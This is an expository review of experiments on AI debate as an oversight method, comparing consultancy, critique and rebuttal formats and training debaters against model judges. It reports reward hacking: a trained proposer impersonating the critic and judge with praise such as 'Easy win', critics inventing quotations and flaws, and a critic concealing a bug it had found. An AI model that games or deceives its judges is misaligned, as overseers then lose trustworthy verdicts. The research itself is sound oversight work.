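A debate gives the judge arguments for both sides as well as replies, and most experiments can't separate the benefit of one from the benefit of the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated them with two new kinds of consultancy. They again used QuALITY with the story hidden from the judge, and tested on 433 questions. The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Arnesen and colleagues first trained it on earlier debates and then had it debate itself, rewarding speeches that made the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts.

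| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single consultancy | Two speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two speeches for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Two speeches for each answer, side by side, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Two speeches for each answer, the second written after reading the opponent's first | 77% |

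Double consultancy is the control needed in Maren's story. The judge reads four speeches, as in the debate, but neither side has seen the other's. Reading both sides and comparing them directly accounts for seven points of the nine-point difference in judge accuracy between single consultancy and debate, and the replies account for at most two.

Even those two points may come from how the models were trained. Arnesen and colleagues used different models for the two roles, training the consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent and the debaters to beat one. With only one turn, double consultancy and debate are the same format, since nobody can reply. Yet at nearly every stage in the second half of training, judges were significantly more accurate with the models trained for debate. So training against an opponent made the speeches more useful even when they contained no replies.

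The breakdown by difficulty also fits this explanation. Arnesen and colleagues asked an early version of the debater which answer it would rather defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. On those questions, judges were almost equally accurate with debate (82.5%) and double consultancy (82.2%). On the questions where it chose wrongly, they were more accurate with debate, at 65.7% compared with 62.0%. If refutation were responsible for debate's lead, the lead should probably be larger where the debater understands the story well enough to see the flaws in its opponent's case.

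They also used the same procedure to train separate debaters for single-turn debates, and found no measurable difference in judges' accuracy between these debates and the two-turn ones. This is close to the experiment suggested for human judges, in which some debates end after one round and both sides know it. It tests the combined effect of giving replies and expecting them.

One of their transcripts suggests why. The debaters are asked why a family is travelling together through space, and one argues for missionary work while the other argues for money. In the second turn, each says the opponent's case is "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. The debater arguing for money then quotes the grandfather grumbling about "these '23 models" and claims that the family's unhappiness with a vehicle it bought proves a financial motive. The speech looks like a rebuttal, but it gives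 the judge no good reason to prefer either answer. An eight-billion-parameter model that picks the wrong side on a third of the questions probably can't write many better rebuttals.

In other cases, the reply is good but the judge fails to use it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about formal logic that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In these puzzles, the task is to work out what follows from a list of statements, such as "Fae is a cat". Eleven of the 12 mistakes were logical errors by the judge, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. Repeating the point in a third round would probably not have helped.

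Kenton and colleagues suspect that models judge debates poorly because their training mostly teaches them to answer questions directly. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge and still found no benefit from replies, but the training itself may have reduced any benefit. When they trained it on consultancies taken from Khan and colleagues, they showed it only the first of three speeches, along with the verdict a person had reached after all three, so the judge practiced guessing the final verdict from an opening statement. Arnesen and colleagues justified this partly by saying that judges in the earlier work had been no more accurate after longer consultancies, but Khan and colleagues report that they were more accurate.

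### How large a gain could these studies have missed?

"No significant effect" could mean that extra rounds do nothing, or that the experiment was too small to detect what they do. When two conditions each have n questions and an accuracy of about p, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n).

With 400 questions and an accuracy of 76%, this gives about six points either way. The table uses the same formula for the other studies, with an assumed accuracy of 75% for Kenton and colleagues. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report probabilities, so the calculation for their study uses an assumed standard deviation of 30 points across questions.

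| Study | Comparison | Questions | Reported effect of the extra rounds or turns | Approximate margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues | One to six rounds | 400 | None for GPT-4-Turbo, harmful for GPT-3.5-Turbo | ±6 points |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, hidden text | One or three rounds | 384 | Not significant | ±6 points |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, no hidden text | One or three rounds | 640 | Not significant | ±5 points |
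| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, images | One or three rounds | 128 | Not significant | ±11 points |
| Arnesen and colleagues | One or two rounds | 433 | None | ±6 points |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, simultaneous | Two or four turns | 100 | +1 point | ±8 points |

These margins are probably too wide, because the formula treats the two conditions as if they used different questions. When a judge sees the same questions at both lengths, only those on which its verdict changes add to the uncertainty. If the extra rounds changed 15% of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts in Khan and colleagues' test, the margin would be just under four points. Arnesen and colleagues' margin may be smaller still. They report that training their debaters raised judge accuracy by four points with p < 10⁻⁶, which would be impossible with a margin of six. But their one-turn and two-turn debates came from separately trained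 models, and one may simply have turned out better than the other, an uncertainty that more questions wouldn't remove.

A gain of ten points from extra rounds, about the size of debate's lead over consultancy in the studies with human judges and hidden stories, would be hard to reconcile with any of the larger experiments. The experiments are too imprecise to rule out a gain of three or four points, although the consistency of their results makes one less likely. A gain of that size would be worth having, since Arnesen and colleagues present their four-point improvement from training as an important step for debate.

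The pooled figures for Kenton and colleagues could also hide opposite effects on different tasks. The theory predicts that extra rounds should help with a logic puzzle that takes several steps to solve, but not with the question about the bile duct. With 128 questions per task, the margin of error for a single task is about 11 points, so a real benefit on logic puzzles could easily go unnoticed, particularly if extra rounds did slight harm on other tasks.

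Even a precise null result for GPT-4-Turbo would be weak evidence about human judges. Khan and colleagues' human judges were 12 points more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo, and some of them wanted longer debates. A person who can follow a rebuttal may benefit from an extra round even if it doesn't help the model.

### What newer models have shown

All of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which wrote weaker rebuttals and made worse judges than current models, so the results show only what those models could do with a longer debate.

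*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found some benefit from later rounds. Its debate system, built on the open model Qwen3-14B (2025), evaluates jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. The paper reports κ (kappa), which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
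| κ | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

The first round raised κ by 0.125. The next two together added less than a third as much, and three rounds cost 44% more than one. After that, κ declined slightly. The differences between two, three, four and five rounds are small enough to be noise, so three may not be the best number. The result is also weak evidence about a judge overseeing a more capable model, because the whole system runs on one modest model. But the pattern is what one would expect if most disputes need one exchange and a few need another.

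Carro and colleagues also gave their three-round debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% before the debate to 90.4% after it (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Debate brought no comparable gain in most of their other settings with model judges. So a strong debater doesn't guarantee that a model judge will benefit, and the rounds might help one judge while misleading another.

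Carro and colleagues have published their debates, so anyone could test this by cutting the transcripts after the first and second rounds and asking GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 for a verdict each time. If Claude Sonnet 4 is accurate after the opening statements and gets worse later, it has the same problem as GPT-3.5-Turbo. If it is already worse after the first round, the extra rounds are not the cause.

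Newer results from proposer-critic debates differ. Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals with no measurable effect on the judge. In their 2026 work on training, Kenton and colleagues found that a deliberately weakened judge did better with a rebuttal. The opposite happened to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge in the six-round test.

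## The first critique compared with later rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues tested whether judges of a proposer-critic debate do any worse when they see the critique but nothing said after it. The debates were about programming and logic problems whose solutions a computer can check, and the judges could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

### Four formats and five pairings

The proposer first writes a solution. In a debate, the critic then reads it and agrees or disagrees, usually with reasons. Two rounds follow in which both debaters write simultaneously. The proposer can answer the critique in the first of these rounds, but the critic can't respond to that answer until the second. Neither may change sides. Finally, the judge labels the solution right or wrong.

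Openings-only debate omits the two later rounds of the full debate, so the judge reads only the solution and the critique. Open consultancy omits the critic instead, and the proposer makes two speeches defending its solution. In openings-only consultancy, the judge reads only the solution. With few exceptions, the judges saw the same solutions in all four formats.

The 976 programming problems came from CodeContests+, a dataset of competition problems in which a program has to pass hidden tests. The logic problems were the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each shows a few pairs of grids linked by an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

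In each pairing, the proposer and critic were copies of one model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same family. Working alone, the debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems. The judges solved 52% to 65% of the programming problems, but only 13% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 29% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the logic puzzles.

Most of the proposed solutions were right, so a judge could get a respectable accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1. For each label, "right" and "wrong", precision is the share of the judge's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of the solutions deserving the label that get it. F1 combines the two:

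F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves all 100 is 70% accurate, with an F1 of 0.82 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that approves 55 of the right solutions and 15 of the wrong ones is also 70% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.79 and 0.50, so its macro-F1 is 0.64.

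### What the critique added and what the speeches added

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report the judges' macro-F1 for all four formats in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the same experiments.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solution only | Solution and proposer's speeches | Solution and critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
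| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings. It made no significant difference in the last two, though the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points. The 14-point lead for the larger Qwen pairing depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. The judge was originally instructed to distrust the proposer's defence and work out its own test, which led it to reject many correct programs when there was no critic. A simpler prompt raised the consultancy score and cut debate's lead to 7.3 points.

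Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, such approvals fell from 18.3% of all verdicts in consultancy to 8.3% in debate. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful error if the verdicts serve as rewards in training, because training would then reinforce the proposer's flawed work.

The last two columns of the table are nearly the same, so the first critique accounts for essentially the whole gain. In the three pairings that benefited, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 99.2%, 94.1% and 96.3% of problems. The paper also gives the net change in the error rate, so readers can calculate how many of the changed verdicts were improvements.

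| Judge | Problems | Verdicts changed by the later speeches | Corrected | Spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 119 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 982 | 63 | 37 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 988 | 132 | 67 | 65 |

Across the five pairings, the later speeches corrected 123 verdicts and made 116 correct ones wrong. This null result is much more precise than those from debates between two advocates, where the margins of error were around six points. For the larger Qwen pairing, the margin of error on the net effect is about 1.2 points, which rules out a gain of more than half a point. The slight loss in that pairing disappeared under the simpler prompt.

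The speeches roughly doubled the amount of text in most pairings, and with Opus they raised the estimated cost per puzzle from $0.76 to $1.55.

The proposer's speeches did sway the judges when there was no critic, changing 28% of Gemini's verdicts and 35% of Opus's. They made the judge more likely to accept right solutions, but also wrong ones. Gemini's wrongful rejections fell from 10.8% to 0.8% of verdicts, while its wrongful approvals rose from 13.3% to 18.3%. Once these judges had a critique, further speeches stopped changing their verdicts.

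The forum post adds three pairings on olympiad-style mathematics, where the results are weaker. Adding a critique to the bare solution raised the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 from 0.64 to 0.71, but left the smaller one at 0.63 and lowered gpt-oss from 0.75 to 0.73. With full debate, gpt-oss only matched its score with the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues count this as a success because debate beat consultancy, in which the proposer's speeches had lowered the judge's score to 0.68. Later rebuttals again gave no consistent benefit, with changes of −2, −5 and +2 points.

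Math problems graded by the final answer may also be a poor test. The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. A critic who exposes such a step is right about the reasoning but may lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

### A critic that found the bug too late

One of the three debates that Elasky and colleagues print in full is about a problem called "Construct a tree". A tree here is a set of n points, each hanging from another except the top one. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. The program has to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or print "No" if there isn't one. With three points, the total is 5 if two points hang from the top one (3 + 1 + 1) and 6 if they form a chain (3 + 2 + 1). The total for n points can't be less than 2n − 1. The proposer's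 program rejects only totals below n, so if asked for three points and a total of 3, it prints "Yes" and a tree whose total is 5.

A judge that saw only the program approved it after retracing the sample inputs. According to the paper's summary, the critic in the debate then argued from the true minimum, and the judge confirmed the point with its own test. But in the printed transcript, the critic opens by tracing five inputs, wrongly passes one that has two points and a total of 2, and concludes that the program has no bugs.

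While preparing its next speech, the critic works out that two points can only give a total of 3, so the program fails on that input. It then recalls an instruction, "Always represent your position as correct," and keeps defending the program. In its last speech, it says that no valid counterexample exists.

This deliberation seems to have leaked into the debate, because the proposer's next speech dismisses "boundary condition concerns" about the same input. The judge traced the program with three points and a total of 3, found the bug and rejected the program with 95% confidence. The judge may have been led to the bug by the faulty trace in the critic's opening, which the judge criticises, or by the leaked deliberation. If the deliberation led it there, a later speech did help, though by accident. The openings-only verdict on this problem would help show which it was.

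A critic that may not change sides can't use a later round to correct its first verdict, which is one of the more useful things a later round could do. In this debate, the critic found the bug on its second look, but the rules required it to hide what it had found.

The critic also agrees with a wrong solution in the printed debate about a logic puzzle. It notes that the proposer's grid contains the input twice, in opposite corners, but then dismisses its own objection. The judge reconsiders the objection, concludes that the input appears exactly once in each example, and rejects the grid. In both debates, the critic's reasoning was more useful than its conclusion.

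### Checking a critique or taking it as testimony

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critique helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critique as a claim to check. Suppose a critic says that a program fails when n is 3. The judge can run through the program with n = 3 to check, or it can treat the statement as testimony, summarising what each side says and deciding whom to believe.

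To measure how often judges did their own checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read a selection of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. No person reviewed these ratings. The table gives the share of these verdicts in which the judge had done so, next to the critic's lead in macro-F1 over the judge that sees only the solution. The leads are calculated from the paper's counts of critics' right and wrong decisions.

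| Judge | Critic's lead | Solution only | Proposer's speeches | Critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +18 points | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | +12 points | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19 points | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | −6 points | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1 point | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The first condition has good support for a sample of five. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with a critique came within three points of the critic's own. Elasky and colleagues also replaced the larger Qwen judge with a model as strong as the critic. The new judge's macro-F1 on bare solutions was 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the Qwen judge, but both reached 0.85 with a critique, so the critique added less for the stronger judge. A more familiar explanation, that models are better at checking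 solutions than at finding them, can't explain why some pairings succeeded and others didn't, because all five debaters were better at checking.

The second condition is harder to establish because both conditions fail in the same two pairings, so the data don't show what happens when the critic is better but the judge doesn't check. A high checking rate doesn't show that the judge thinks independently either, since a judge can write out a long check and still reach the critic's conclusion. The post by Elasky and colleagues reports that the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics err more often on hard problems, which explains part of the drop, but the post still concludes that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping".

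The paper's main example of a judge failing to check is also wrong, because the printed transcript shows that the judge did check. A gpt-oss proposer has written a program that fails the hidden tests. According to the paper, the critic correctly points out that the program goes wrong when n is 0, and the judge invents a line of code that handles this case. But the program in the transcript contains that line, and the critic was attacking a different, simpler program. The judge compared the criticism with the real code, found it false and approved the solution, although accepting the criticism would have led to the right verdict.

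The critic's opening in that debate states only its decision to disagree and gives no reasons. If gpt-oss critics often did this, judges in the openings-only format often had no argument to check, and a rate of 16% would be weak evidence of how willing they are to check one. Someone could count such openings in the outputs that accompany the paper's code.

### Why this doesn't make rebuttal worthless

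The critique is itself a reply, and in the three successful pairings it raised the judge's accuracy by 14 to 19 points over the solution alone. So the evidence in this setting favours keeping the first reply and stopping there.

Even as a test of later speeches, the comparison favored the first critique, because critics agreed with the proposer in 68% to 82% of debates, depending on the pairing. In those debates neither side rebutted the other, and both mostly used the later speeches to repeat that the solution was right. A better test would count only the debates in which the critic objected.

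The proposer also had few false objections to correct. Rebuttal matters most when a critic attacks a correct solution, which happened in only 1% to 2% of the logic debates and 3% to 11% of the programming debates. With the larger Qwen models the rate was 3.5%, so a perfect defence against false objections could have raised the judge's accuracy by at most 3.5 points. This fits the theoretical expectation that rebuttal helps mainly against mistaken or dishonest critics.

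When critics did make false objections, they didn't back down. In one logic debate, the critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, then repeated the mistake after the proposer quoted the row again. In a programming debate, the critic traced the code but left out a step that reduces a counter. The proposer pointed this out, and the critic repeated the same faulty trace. A critic that is banned from changing sides has little reason to respond differently.

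In the simultaneous format, each side writes its last speech without seeing the other's, so neither can answer the other's final argument. Sequential speeches might work better, but these experiments didn't test them. The pairings also cover only two model families on code and two on logic, and the judge always comes from the same family as the debaters. A judge from another family might not share the critic's blind spots and might benefit more from a longer discussion.

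The first version of the post concludes only that one critique was a good substitute for a full debate when untrained debaters were used to label solutions. This narrow conclusion is suitable because training could teach debaters to use later rounds better, and the experiment didn't test that.

### Is this still debate?

Julian Michael, who worked on several of the earlier debate experiments, raised two objections under the post. The first was that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues accepted the general point but showed that it couldn't explain their results. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, random guessing with the judge's actual approval rates would give debate a lead of about one point over consultancy, whereas the observed lead was 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points in that pairing and by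 about 11 in each of the logic pairings.

Michael's other objection was that the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", because the critic may agree with the proposer. Michael thought research on overseeing AI should test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues conceded that their debates weren't adversarial. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, one debater in an open debate could choose its answer, but the other had to oppose it. Elasky and colleagues dropped that requirement at Kenton's suggestion, to make the comparison with open consultancy as fair as possible. An open consultant can defend an honest answer, so the critic in a debate should also be able to give an honest opinion.

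That is a good reason for the design if the goal is to get better labels from cooperative models, but Michael's objection is serious if the goal is to measure the value of rebuttal. The prompts described the exchange as a collaborative review and told critics that they would lose by disagreeing with a solution judged correct. Critics under those instructions rarely invent flaws, so judges rarely need the proposer's defence. A critic that gained from every rejected solution would have a motive to invent flaws, and one unanswered critique might then be much less reliable. Elasky and colleagues say they want to train debaters under both kinds of incentive.

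## Extra rounds when debaters are optimised to win

Elasky and colleagues found that later rebuttals hardly changed a judge's verdicts, but they don't conclude that rebuttals are worthless in training. A mistake that the judge makes on one answer in a hundred lowers test accuracy by only one percentage point, but in training, where verdicts serve as rewards, it can change what the proposer writes.

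Suppose 70% of a proposer's answers are right, 29% are ordinary wrong answers, and 1% are wrong answers stated so confidently that the judge always approves them. The judge approves 80% of the right answers and 30% of the ordinary wrong ones. In a crude model of training, each update multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. Now suppose one more speech in the debate halves the judge's approval rate for the confident wrong answers and changes nothing else.

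| Updates | Approval rate, no extra speech | Right answers, no extra speech | Right answers, extra speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 66% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 81% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 82% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 91% | 45% | Over 99% |

At the start, the extra speech changes one verdict in 200, which few experiments could detect. After 20 updates, it determines whether most answers are right. A real model's accuracy would stay well below 99%, because it can't solve every problem. Without the extra speech, approval keeps rising while accuracy rises and then falls. Researchers call this pattern reward hacking, or judge hacking when the reward comes from a judge's verdict. The same arithmetic would be a reason to leave out an extra speech that made some rare kind of wrong answer more convincing.

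Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, prove a related result about judges who make mistakes. Their learner answers a series of questions, holds a debate about each answer and sees the judge's verdict, but never sees the true answer. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every guess, k wrong labels eventually add only slightly more than k mistakes. For debate, Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but a number proportional to d × k if the judge gets k debates wrong. With d = 10, five misjudged debates could cause about 50 mistakes. These are worst cases, and the proof doesn't compare debates of different lengths, but it shows that counting a judge's errors may greatly underestimate the harm those errors do in training.

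### Training against a judge that never changes

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the training experiment that introduced the formats A, AB and ABA. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human rater. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both Alice and Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

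The task was competition mathematics, and the judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice for matching them. That run gives a rough upper limit on what training on a judge's rewards could achieve.

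Alice and Bob split a fixed reward according to the judge's votes. This gave Bob a reason to attack even correct solutions, which the critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues did not have. Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that he may lie. They care only about Alice's first answer, because after training they would keep that and discard the rest of the debate.

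They measured the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it approves, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

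Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, 75 of them right. Early in training, the judge approves 70 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 80% and its MCC is 0.40. Later it approves 74 of the right ones and 23 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only to 76%, but its MCC falls to 0.17 because it now approves almost everything, so its approval carries little information. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training.

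In format A, where the judge read only Alice's solution, the judge's accuracy fell steadily. In the problem for one late solution, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, given that the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so she counted only the ways to choose which of the first seven letters remain and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon, and the right answer is 704.

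The rest of Alice's response is mostly praise in the voices of Bob and the judge, including "Easy win." The real judge approved the response. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of Alice's responses by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic (format AB), Alice didn't develop the impersonation, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes said a problem was flawed. The judge's MCC stayed steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

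| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge reads the solution (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and critique (AB) | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45.

This percentage is imprecise. The ceiling comes from a single run, and if it were at the lower end of its 95% interval (75.9%), the recovered share would be about 66%. Kenton and colleagues' published bounds imply a margin of about 1.4 points either way on the 2.1-point gain. They acknowledge that the real uncertainty is larger because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

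The levelling off matters more in practice than the two points, because on a task without known answers a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. However, Kenton and colleagues set the learning rate four times lower for debate to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Part of debate's stability could therefore reflect slower training. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how format A would have performed at the lower rate.

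This is less likely to explain the whole effect because debate reached a higher peak and stayed there. When the researchers matched versions of Alice and Bob from nearby stages of training, both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through, but Alice's accuracy didn't collapse during the rest of training.

### A rebuttal helps when the judge can't check for itself

To test whether a rebuttal matters more to a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, which left it hardly able to solve a problem on its own. With this weakened judge, the judge's MCC was most stable under ABA, followed by AB and then A, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. The weakened judge with a rebuttal produced nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge without one. In preliminary runs with the standard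 judge, ABA had no advantage over AB.

The critic's behaviour suggests why. Against the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. In a rebuttal, Alice can point out that a quotation isn't in her solution.

The standard judge could often detect a bluff by itself. In one AB debate, Bob claimed that Alice's correct solution to a geometric sequence problem mishandled the case where the first term is zero. The judge worked through that case, found that she had handled it correctly, and sided with her. A rebuttal to a mistaken or dishonest critic therefore adds little if the judge can tell without it that the criticism is wrong.

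The training method is another possible cause of the ordering. For each problem, the program picked one speech in the debate at random and trained the model only on that speech, so Alice's solutions got all of the training in A, half in AB and a third in ABA. The judge deteriorated most slowly in ABA, where solutions got the least training. Comparing the formats after equal numbers of updates to Alice's solutions, rather than equal numbers of training steps, would show how much of the ordering remains.

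Kenton and colleagues plot these results as curves without stating the accuracies, so the size of the rebuttal's benefit is also hard to judge. The finding is still the best evidence so far that a rebuttal can be worth adding to a critique, because it comes from training with a critic that has an incentive to lie.

This result seems to contradict Khan and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5-Turbo became a less accurate judge as debates grew longer. But the two judges were weak in different ways. GPT-3.5-Turbo was a less capable model, and its debates lasted up to six rounds. The weakened Gemini judge was a newer model that wasn't allowed to think before answering, and it had to read only one more short speech. A rebuttal may help a judge that can follow an argument but can't construct one, and may confuse a judge that can do neither.

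### Better verdicts from worse arguments

A rebuttal may improve a judge's verdicts even if it is not a good argument. In the ABA runs, Alice learned to write in bold and capitals and to accuse Bob of misconduct. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement in judgment a tentative sign that extra turns help, but say the speeches weren't what they had hoped for.

In the printed ABA debate, Alice correctly solves two equations, y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ. Bob identifies no error, but he asks the judge to look closely at the derivative of (ln t)/t, which part of her argument depends on. Alice replies that Bob "misrepresents my argument", although he described it roughly accurately. She then repeats the derivative, which is correct. The judge sides with Alice, noting that Bob has offered no valid challenge.

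The judge may not have needed this rebuttal. One version of Bob's instructions told him that if he couldn't find a mistake, he should not admit it but should point to the part of the solution that most needed checking. A judge who knew this could have inferred from Bob's speech alone that he had found nothing. A simple test would be to show the judge the same debate without Alice's last speech.

Bob's other set of instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. Both sets of instructions led to the same mixture of real objections and quibbles about the wording of the problem, because the rewards had overridden the prompt. This answers part of Julian Michael's objection to testing debate with cooperative critics, since an instruction to cooperate won't keep a critic cooperative once attacking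 earns more reward.

Rewards also overrode harmful instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, training brought her accuracy back to about its usual peak. With the weakened judge, they also told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict. Bob kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, but Alice's accuracy still reached roughly the normal level. So the proposer's accuracy can recover while the judge gets worse, as long as right answers still win more often than wrong ones.

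### Why critics need a word limit

All of these results come from debates that limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a growing penalty for going over. Alice's opening solution and Bob's private reasoning had no length limit.

Without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer during training, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, she gets no more reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one, so she can't learn from the reward. The researchers now think that debate training leads players to hack the judge by default unless the rules restrain them.

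The runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words developed similarly and reached similar peaks. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. Fifty words are usually enough to identify a faulty step in a worked solution. In one AB debate, Alice found the minimum of an expression using a value its variables could never take. Bob explained the error in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the solution.

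A short limit may exclude useful criticism as well as bluster. An objection to a research plan, for example, might need several paragraphs of context, and a judge that is unreliable on arguments of that length can't assess it. The limit also covered Alice's rebuttals, so the advantage of ABA was shown only for brief replies. These experiments don't show whether a longer rebuttal would correct a dishonest critique better or would let Alice win the way Bob did.

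### Testing rounds without training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment imitated them in 2026 with best-of-N sampling. The researchers had a model write many speeches and favoured those that scored best with the judge, without updating the model. This let them strengthen the proposer, the critic or the rebuttals separately, which is difficult in training.

A small invented example illustrates the method. A proposer has written two programs, a wrong one, X, and a right one, Y. The critic has two possible critiques of each program, and the proposer has two possible rebuttals to each critique. Each score is the probability the judge gives to a program being right.

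| Program | Score alone | Critique | Score after critique | Scores after the two rebuttals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X (wrong) | 0.90 | Vague doubts | 0.80 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| X (wrong) | 0.90 | A real failing input | 0.30 | 0.25, 0.35 |
| Y (right) | 0.70 | Vague doubts | 0.60 | 0.65, 0.70 |
| Y (right) | 0.70 | An invented failing input | 0.20 | 0.40, 0.75 |

Without a critic, the proposer submits X, which scores 0.90, rather than Y, which scores 0.70. With a critic, each program's score is the one it gets after its most damaging critique. A true critique lowers X to 0.30 and a false one lowers Y to 0.20, so the proposer still submits X.

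With rebuttals, the calculation starts from the last speech and works backwards. The proposer would choose the better rebuttal to each critique, which gives scores of 0.85 and 0.35 for X, and 0.70 and 0.75 for Y. The critic expects this and chooses the critique that leaves the lower score, which is 0.35 for X and 0.70 for Y. Against Y, the critic now prefers vague doubts, because a good rebuttal exposes the invented input. The proposer therefore submits Y, the correct program. This method of alternately maximising and minimising the score is called min-max.

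In this example, the rebuttals would also have led to the right program if both sides had picked their later speeches at random, with X averaging 0.55 and Y 0.625. Adding a round and optimising the speeches in it are therefore separate changes, and Arcadia tested both.

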